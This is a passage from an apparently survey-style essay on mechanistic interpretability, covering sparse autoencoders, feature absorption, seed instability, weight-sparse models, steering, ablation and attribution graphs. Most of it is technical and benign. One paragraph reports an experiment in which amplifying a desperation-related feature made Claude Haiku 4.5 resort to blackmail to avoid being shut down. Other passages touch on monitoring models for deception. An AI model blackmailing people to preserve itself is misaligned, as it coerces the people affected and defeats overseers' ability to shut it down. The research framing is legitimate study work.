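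The pentagon model from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how weights can help identify active features. When the features at 0° and 144° are both active, an SAE given only h = Wx activates the one at 72° instead. W can be divided into five parts, one for each column, so that each part takes one entry of x and writes to h in one direction. On this input, the part for 72° receives a zero and contributes nothing. Changing its strength therefore leaves h the same, whereas weakening the part for 0° or 144° changes h. The weights and the input together identify the right features, which h alone could not. In a real language model, the input vector is itself a mixture of many features, so irrelevant parts receive small numbers instead of exact zeros and are harder to separate from the relevant ones.

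*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a new version of this approach to a language model and makes the test harder. Weakening parts by random amounts is a weak test when there are thousands of them, because the random errors largely cancel. Ten thousand errors of equal size and random sign add up to roughly 100 times the size of one, but amounts chosen to make all the errors push the same way would bring the total to 10,000 times the size of one. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the ablations that do the most damage, and trains the parts so that even those barely change the output. If a part is supposed to be irrelevant to an input, no way of weakening it should matter. The usual training of an SAE includes no test this strict.

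Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer live parts in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the neurons stored many more features than their number, one would expect more live parts than neurons. This evidence is only suggestive, because VPD favors short lists of parts and may miss parts that matter only on very rare inputs.

Another advantage of dividing the weights over reading neurons is that it covers attention. Attention layers have no neurons in the MLP sense, and the clean neurons that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues report don't explain how a model selects which earlier token to draw on. Weight matrices determine this too, and parameter decomposition treats them like any others. The drawback is that researchers again depend on parts that an optimiser has learned. They have to decide how strongly to reward short lists of parts, and a different decision can give different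 parts.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, and spreading a concept over many neurons would have used connections the network needed for other computations.

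Sparse weights also make the individual entries of the residual stream the natural units of analysis, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. In an ordinary transformer, such a rotation makes no difference.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task. A person can check every step the model takes in one of these tasks, which is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the output.

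In another task, the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism, before observing the error, that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Most explanations of neurons or dictionary elements have not led to a successful prediction of this kind.

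On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

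No developer would accept that for a commercial model, and an explanation of a sparse model may not apply to the ordinary models that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In early results, changing a readable part of the sparse model and translating the change back had some of the expected effects on the dense model. Whether this explains the dense model depends on how closely the two models' computations match, and the same issue arises with transcoders.

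## Whether there is one correct decomposition

The same network can be divided into SAE elements, neurons or weight components. One of these decompositions may be right and the others wrong, or each may suit a different purpose. Realists about decomposition think that a trained network has natural parts, and that a decomposition is correct if it identifies them, whatever anyone wants to use it for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the list of parts many researchers hope to find as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no part divides into smaller ones.

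Explanatory pluralists think that one decomposition is better than another only for a particular purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends this view with examples from biology. Biologists treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step when they explain a brain circuit, but they also explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is the only mechanistic one. The same would hold for neural networks, where one decomposition might be best for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception.

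A realist can accept that cells and organs are both real. Every organ consists of whole cells, so a list of organs and a list of cells are compatible. Two equally good lists would challenge realism only if they cut across each other, so that a part on one list contained pieces of several parts on the other. Researchers have found that decompositions vary in many ways, but only some of these are of this kind.

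### Splitting and merging

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, an element often splits into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found an element for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text, that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Such splitting is usually harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one element for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and together they cover the same tokens as a single "starts with L" element would.

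Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries contain only finer versions of the same elements. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 elements, and inserted elements from larger SAEs into smaller ones. The reconstruction improved if the new element carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and got worse if the smaller SAE was now representing something twice. Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text that activates it, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose twice as much as the larger one's.

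Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but larger ones have a different problem, because some of their elements each resemble several elements of a smaller dictionary. To break such elements down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", which rebuilds each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 elements from about four elements of a second dictionary of 2,304. It split an element for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an element's components, a language model picked the right element from five candidates 73 per cent of the time.

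The larger elements thus share components, but splitting them into those components may not give a more correct decomposition. The meta-SAE left about 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained, and that remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model can also use a mixture as a unit. The imaginary model with directions for cities and their attributes used the whole Oslo direction to look up the city's mayor, although that direction was a mixture of attributes.

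### Why a sparsity penalty can favour the wrong parts

In the earlier example of the red square, a penalty on total activity favours one merged element with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 over two separate elements with a total strength of 2. If the two features always occur together, we cannot tell from the activations that merging them is wrong, even if later layers use them separately.

An SAE can also merge features when the activations contain evidence that they are separate. Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature, the parent, was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and the others on 5 per cent each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four elements recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the other features, the child, occur only when the parent did, just as a token can be "short" only if it starts with S. The SAE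 now showed what they call absorption: its element for the parent did not activate when the child was present, and its element for the child had a direction that included the parent's.

The table works out the penalty for the parent and child in this model, assuming directions of length 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | Activity with separate elements | Activity with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
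| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Absorption lowers the penalty by about a tenth without losing accuracy or adding elements. Merging independent features helps less and uses up a place in the dictionary. If two features each occur on 5 per cent of inputs, they coincide on only 0.25 per cent, so an element for the pair would reduce the average activity by only about 0.0015. A large dictionary has more places to spare for such combinations. Merging lowers the penalty even more in SAEs that penalise the number of active elements, since one active element replaces two.

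Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One SAE element seems to stand for "starts with S" and is active on most such tokens, but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe can read the first letter from its activations. The information comes from an element for the word "short". Its direction overlaps with the probe's only a fifth as much as the main element's does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" element greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the right letter, but ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component.

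"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption is worse than splitting because people cannot see it from the examples they usually inspect, which are passages that activate the main element. Those passages all fit the element's label, and they don't include the exceptions, where the element should activate but doesn't. Such exceptions hardly matter in a spelling task, but an element labelled "deception" might have similar ones, and someone using it to detect deception would not know which they were.

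### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The random seed determines the numbers from which SAE training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 elements, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then matched each element of one SAE with an element of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an element as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42 per cent of elements were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's elements appeared in none of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

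The elements not shared between training runs had worse descriptions on average, but many had good ones, so a single run misses some readable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a full list of the features the model uses.

A smaller share of elements reappears under a second seed as dictionaries get larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8 per cent of elements had a match in dictionaries of 512 elements, 87.0 per cent in dictionaries of 4,096, and 54.5 per cent in dictionaries of 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many elements active at a time, which Paulo and Belrose found also reduces agreement. However, nearly half of the elements in the largest of these dictionaries also had a match in every larger dictionary in the comparison, which would be unlikely if they were only artefacts of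 the method. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable while rare ones vary, and recommend that researchers publish stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

### Many circuits in one small network

Several different circuits can also reproduce the same behavior, even in a network small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

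A single neuron can fit two interpretations because a logic gate has only two output values, while a neuron's activation can have more. Suppose a neuron counts how many of its two binary inputs are 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who sets the threshold for "on" between 0 and 1 will call it an OR gate, and someone who sets it between 1 and 2 will call it an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network whose states responded to interventions as the steps of one of the algorithms would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places. These explanations all answer the same question at the same level of detail, but they give different algorithms or locations. They therefore don't complement each other as biologists' accounts of cells and organs do, because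 those accounts answer different questions.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models also use their neurons for many tasks, which may limit the number of interpretations, but nobody can list all the circuits in one to check.

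Many circuits are found partly because the test checks whether a circuit can do the task on its own, whereas in the intact network all the neurons are active together. If a network has redundant components, many different subsets will pass, and none of them has to fully explain what the network does. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that an extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts a circuit leaves out.

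### Features on circles and curves

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently. A set of dog breeds is also reducible, since a dog has only one breed. Position on a circle is irreducible, because each coordinate limits the other without determining it.

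Engels and colleagues grouped SAE elements with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months arranged the same way. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. They moved the model's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly despite having the circle, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

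The sparsity penalty explains why one circle becomes many elements. Four elements pointing along the axes of the plane could reconstruct any point on the circle, but a point halfway between two axes would need a strength of 0.71 on both, for a total of 1.41. If each day has its own element, the total is only 1. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show more generally that an SAE can represent a curved feature either with a small group of elements that together span the space around it, or with many elements that each cover a stretch of the curve, and that no individual element reveals the shape in either case.

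*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the circle is the real feature and the seven elements are fragments of it. If the circle were a continuous scale, a point between Wednesday and Thursday should mean something, perhaps Wednesday evening. Engels and colleagues had found that the phrase "very late on" shifted a day's activation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues found that such shifts were small, at most about 6 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and that phrases about the weather caused similar shifts.

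They then had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by at most about a minute. A push of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When they steered steadily around the circle from an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. For weekdays, a list of seven separate elements may therefore mislead people less than a continuous circle, although the list omits their order. Days are discrete, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so a quantity that varies smoothly might behave differently.

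The number of characters in a line varies much more smoothly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting characters. They found ten dictionary elements for the count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 per cent of their variation. The ten elements reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the corresponding part for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

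The curve and the ten elements both accurately describe the same representation, and researchers can translate one into the other, but they differ in convenience. The model calculates how much room is left by comparing the count with the line width. In terms of the curve, attention heads do this by rotating one curve until it lines up with another. In terms of elements, the same step consists of many separate interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But fitting a curve takes researchers a lot of time and works best when they already know which quantity to look for. In this case, the researchers had made little progress before they looked at the elements.

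### Do stable subspaces rescue realism?

A realist can reply to the results on seeds that researchers have been comparing the wrong things. Two SAEs might represent the same region of activation space with different directions, as two surveyors might map the same field with differently angled grids. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this idea with 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 elements, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the elements reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer.

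Removing the stable elements harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable elements mostly responded to superficial things such as fragments of words. Individually they rarely reappeared in another SAE, but as a group they spanned nearly the same subspace in each. This subspace had fewer dimensions than the one spanned by the stable elements.

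To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but its 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This is good evidence that the variation between seeds has structure, but the structure is less tidy than the word "subspace" suggests. By the study's measure, the unstable elements in GPT-2 occupy about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, which narrows down their location much less than knowing that they lie in a plane. The artificial example also counts against the realist in one respect, because its plane contained 20 definite features and a researcher who settled for the plane would have missed them all.

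Stability across seeds is also poor evidence that a part is correct. Absorption lowers the training loss, so SAEs trained from many different seeds will probably absorb the same features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the most stable SAEs were those that penalise total activity, and this penalty is lower for one merged element than for two separate ones. Stability does help rule out some mistakes. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, few elements were stable, although automated descriptions of the elements could still score well.

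Given results like these, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to treat the choice of part (neuron, direction or subspace) as a hypothesis and to revise it if something else turns out to be more constant. This moderate approach is a sensible way to look for a network's natural divisions without assuming that they are at the level where a tool happens to find something.

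### A fault in the method or in the goal

Some of the non-uniqueness clearly comes from the method. Chanin and colleagues chose the features in their toy model, so it had a correct decomposition, but the SAE didn't recover it. Disagreement between dictionaries therefore doesn't show that a network has no correct decomposition, though the toy models don't show that real networks have one, because researchers chose the toy models' features.

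Two decompositions would be evidence against the goal itself if they cut across each other and did equally well on every test, including tests of the weights and of interventions. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. None of the results on networks is quite like this, because split elements fit inside broader ones, the curve and its ten elements can be translated into each other, and the XOR circuits passed only a weak test.

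The imaginary model with cities and attributes comes closer. Its circuits use both the Oslo direction and the climate direction, so the city list and the attribute list are both real by any test of use. Yet the lists divide the activation differently, and each alone sums to it. If a realist counts all 1,050 directions as real parts, the parts overlap and there is no longer one correct way to divide the activation. If real models contain many cases like this, the parts premise could be true even though no single decomposition is correct. This weaker realism seems the most defensible position on the present evidence, because what later layers read from an activation does not depend on anyone's purpose, whereas how finely to describe it often does.

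Pluralists can still call a decomposition false, or at least the claims that people base on it. For example, if an element is inactive on "short", the claim that it is active on every token starting with S is false, whatever the researcher's purpose. Gupta and colleagues tested another such claim, that the model represents Wednesday evening as a point between Wednesday and Thursday, and did not confirm it. But pluralists need to fix the purpose in advance, because almost any decomposition is useful for something, so a researcher who chooses the purpose afterwards can almost always find one that fits.

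Pluralism also helps less when conflicting decompositions serve the same purpose. Any of the 85 circuits will do for predicting the XOR network's outputs, but they can imply different results when a particular neuron fails, and an experiment can show which are wrong. Monitoring a language model is more like predicting the effects of a failed neuron. If two SAEs trained with different seeds give conflicting results on whether the model is representing an intention to deceive its user, someone monitoring for deception needs to know which is right.

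## Whether features explain what a model does

Even a complete list of features with correct labels would not explain why a model gave a particular answer. A label describes what a feature responds to, but an explanation has to describe what the feature does and how other parts of the model depend on it. Philosophers of science have long studied what such explanations require, mostly with examples from biology, and their work helps in judging the evidence about language models.

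### Mechanisms, correlations and labels

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. In an electric doorbell, for example, pressing the button closes a circuit, the current magnetises a coil, the coil pulls a hammer, and the hammer strikes the bell. The button, coil, hammer and bell are the entities, and closing, magnetising, pulling and striking are the activities. The organisation matters too, because the same parts wired in the wrong order would not ring.

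A correlation, however reliable, does not explain why a bell rings. The hammer's shadow moves every time the bell rings, but blocking the light would remove the shadow without stopping the sound. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation centers on this kind of test. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, in a way that could affect the second only through the first, would change the second.

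If a box on the wall rings, calling it a "ringing device" does not explain how it rings. Similarly, if researchers label an element "refusal" because it is active when the model refuses, and then say that the model refused because its refusal element was active, they have only restated what they observed.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies this view of mechanisms to neural networks. Following William Bechtel and others, he describes three tasks. In decomposition, scientists divide a system into parts and its behaviour into simpler operations. In localisation, they work out which part performs which operation. In recomposition, which is optional, they build a working model from what they have learned. The curve detector that Olah and colleagues built by setting weights by hand is a rare example of recomposition in neural network research.

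Each part of a mechanism has a mechanism of its own, so explanations have to stop somewhere. An electrician can stop at the magnet without explaining magnetism. A neuron's arithmetic is simple enough to need no further explanation, but Rabiza points out that it rarely reveals what the neuron contributes to the network's behaviour.

### The right output and the right steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match, meaning that over some range of inputs, the values it gives for each layer are close to the model's activations at that layer.

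An explanation that matches only a network's outputs can predict its normal behaviour perfectly and still be useless for predicting its faults. Suppose a network adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and someone explains it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both give the same answer for every n, such as 5,050 for n = 100. But if the network sometimes stopped after adding 60, it would answer 1,830, and the formula gives no reason to expect that mistake.

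The faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits measures behaviour, so it doesn't test whether anyone has described the neurons' roles correctly.

Explanatory faithfulness is harder to apply. An exact copy of a network matches all its activations but explains nothing, so an explanation also has to be simpler than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that being shorter isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. Their definition also assumes that each model has one internal account for explanations to match. The many perfect circuits in the small XOR network are some reason to doubt this.

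### Five claims about a part

Hu and colleagues use examples from neuroscience to separate claims about parts that researchers often run together. The table adapts their distinctions.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The part represents a property | Researchers can decode the property from it | Whether anything later in the network uses it |
| The network uses that information | Removing the information changes later activations or the output | Which computation it enters |
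| The part is causally relevant | Ablating or steering it changes the behaviour | What the part contributes |
| The part has a particular role | Interventions have the specific effects that the role predicts, and no others | How the part depends on other parts |
| The parts form an organised mechanism | Interventions on several parts reveal how they depend on one another | Whether the account holds for other inputs and other models |

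Hu and colleagues intend researchers to return to earlier principles when needed, because later evidence may lead them to choose different parts. Every result also depends on how researchers measured it. For example, how important a part appears can vary with how they corrupt the input and which change in the output they measure.

The gap between representing and using information also exists in brains. Researchers can decode an object's category, such as whether it is an animal, from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

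Evidence from interventions can also mislead if it consists only of averages. Suppose an intervention raises the share of prompts that a model refuses from 40 to 70 per cent. For every hundred prompts, it may have turned 30 compliant answers into refusals, or turned 45 compliant answers into refusals and 15 refusals into compliant answers. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that an intervention changes how often a model refuses from the claim that it would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. Neither claim implies that the intervention would work against a new kind of attack.

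### What steering shows

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that the amplified direction can influence what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use. Amplification can push an activation far beyond its usual range, where it may have effects it never has otherwise. Even within the usual range, adding a vector that makes the words "Golden Gate" more likely will produce more mentions of the bridge, whether or not the model normally relies on that vector to talk about it.

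To learn what the direction ordinarily does, researchers would have to weaken it in conversations where it is already active. If it carries the information that the conversation is about the Golden Gate Bridge, weakening it should make the model worse at answering questions about that bridge but should not affect its answers about the Eiffel Tower. Getting the model to talk fluently about the bridge where it is irrelevant tests neither prediction.

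In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two elements that look almost identical by the usual criteria but play different roles. Both are active on text about the colour green and when the model answers a question about the colour of grass, and both make words for green more likely. When the researchers inhibited one of them, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change the answer.

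The two elements differ in which later elements they connect to. The element that mattered connects to elements for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects mostly to elements for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours. The researchers therefore predicted that this second element would matter if they asked for the hex value of green. As predicted, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. This experiment supports a claim about the element's role, because the researchers used that role to predict the effect, and the label "green" did not distinguish the two elements.

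The group then tested whether such connections help more generally. They collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking elements. In each set, only one element changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the elements by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. On their scale, 0 means the right element always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

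| Information about each element | Average rank of the right element |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than chance with only the texts, which are the usual basis for labels, and was often wrong even with all the information. The test was harder than usual because the researchers had chosen elements that looked alike, and it included only ten sets. But the text-only result suggests that someone can know when an element is active and still know almost nothing about what it does.

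The researchers also amplified several elements related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the elements made it resort to blackmail when amplified, and that element's connections suggested that it was related to acting on desperation rather than discussing it. This result would help someone choose which element to monitor, but like the Golden Gate example, it shows only what happens when researchers amplify part of a model. It does not show that the same element would be responsible if the model resorted to blackmail without this intervention.

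### Parts that compensate for each other

Ablation seems to test a part's ordinary role more directly, because it removes something the model was already using. However, later parts of a language model can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, an effect researchers call self-repair, and the amount of compensation varies from one input to another.

Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to a model's preference for the right answer. When researchers remove it, a later head that had been contributing nothing adds 2 points. The preference falls by only 1 point, so the first head seems a third as important as it was. The later head seems irrelevant if researchers remove it alone, although the model depends on it when the first head is missing.

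Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues point out that suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but that a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden change upsets the regions that receive signals from the silenced one. Setting an activation to zero might similarly disrupt a network by giving later layers a combination of values they did not encounter in training.

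Measuring the parts after the ablated one helps to separate these effects. If a later head becomes more active after the ablation, researchers can hold it at its original value and measure again. In the invented case above, the preference would then fall by the full 3 points. That fall measures what the first head contributed to the original answer, while the earlier result of 1 measures how much the model needs that head.

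Intervening on several parts at once can also reveal how they are organised. In an experiment described by Hu and colleagues, mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay, while areas in both halves of the brain sustained activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. So either side could maintain the plan and help restore the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have shown.

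### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the best-known attempt to trace a whole chain of features in a commercial model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) studied a single fact. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have used a memorised association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

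Lindsey and colleagues used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in detail. It has four main steps.

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. For Haiku, it had 30 million elements. Putting it in place of those layers gives a "replacement model".
2. For one prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real ones. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, at the values they had in the original model.
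3. They calculate how much each active element contributes to each later one and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, with elements as nodes and contributions as connections.
4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output, and group elements with similar meanings by hand.

With attention fixed, the contributions to an element add up. In an invented example, an element that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 units from Texas elements, 2 from elements that promote capitals and 1 from Dallas elements, for a total of 6. The graph then implies that removing the Texas contribution would leave 3. The graph is useful because it yields many predictions of this kind from a single answer.

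The error terms guarantee that the adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that it reaches the answer in the same way. Without the error terms, the largest replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers had restricted the test prompts to ones where the original was right but not very confident.

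In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one path led from Dallas elements to Texas elements and then to elements that promote "Austin". Another led from elements for the word "capital" to elements that promote the name of some capital, and then to "Austin". A direct connection also linked Dallas to Austin. So according to the graph, the model combined two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of elements at a time by setting each of its elements to a negative multiple of the element's usual strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

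The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers identified a group of elements for California using a second prompt, which asked about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the Texas elements had merely been correlated with the answer, replacing them should not have produced another state's capital. The test therefore supports the view that these elements determine which state's capital later parts of the model name. When the researchers substituted places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new elements more strongly.

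It is less clear how much the model normally relies on each route. The swap shows that when researchers artificially strengthen the route through the state, it can override the shortcut, but not that it contributes more on the original prompt. The shortcut might be partly an artefact of the transcoder. Because the transcoder's elements can write to many layers, a single element can represent in one step a process that takes the original model several. The penalty on activity favours this if it requires fewer active elements.

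The same methods can test when a part has its effect. Asked to continue a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Elements for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these elements and activated one for "green" at each token position in turn. Only the intervention at the line break changed the final word. This supports the claim that these elements help to plan the line, because elements that merely promoted the next word should have had their effect just before the final word. The researchers found elements for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

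### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they think even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does on those prompts. The published cases are good evidence that the mechanisms they describe exist, but a poor basis for estimating how much of the model's behaviour has a simple explanation.

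Sometimes an error term contains the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace how Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph included elements related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them. An error term feeds into later nodes but has no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there. Unusual inputs like this are difficult because the transcoder learned mostly from ordinary text.

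Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also fails to explain why the model attends to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph for this prompt correctly connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits the step of finding "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter B in its answer back to the B among the options, without explaining how the model had identified that option as the right one. The researchers found three elements that seem to mark correct answers and confirmed through interventions that these were important, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

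Ameisen and colleagues also measured explanatory faithfulness more directly, by making the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The predicted influence of one element on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over more layers. A single connection in a graph is therefore better supported than a long chain, which explanations of complicated behaviour often need.

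### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can check a method by applying it where they already know much of the answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which a model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 that certain neurons in GPT-2 small work together to do this, promoting years later than the first one and suppressing earlier ones.

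Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 elements on the same model and produced an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence. Many of the influential elements were relevant, and finding them took much less work than the original study. One element promoted even numbers after odd ones but was also active in phrases like "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

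But the result was less tidy than the known mechanism. The element that contributed most to one of the likely answers promoted large numbers, especially those over 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war had begun in 1790. Another element contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, which are often wrong in this task.

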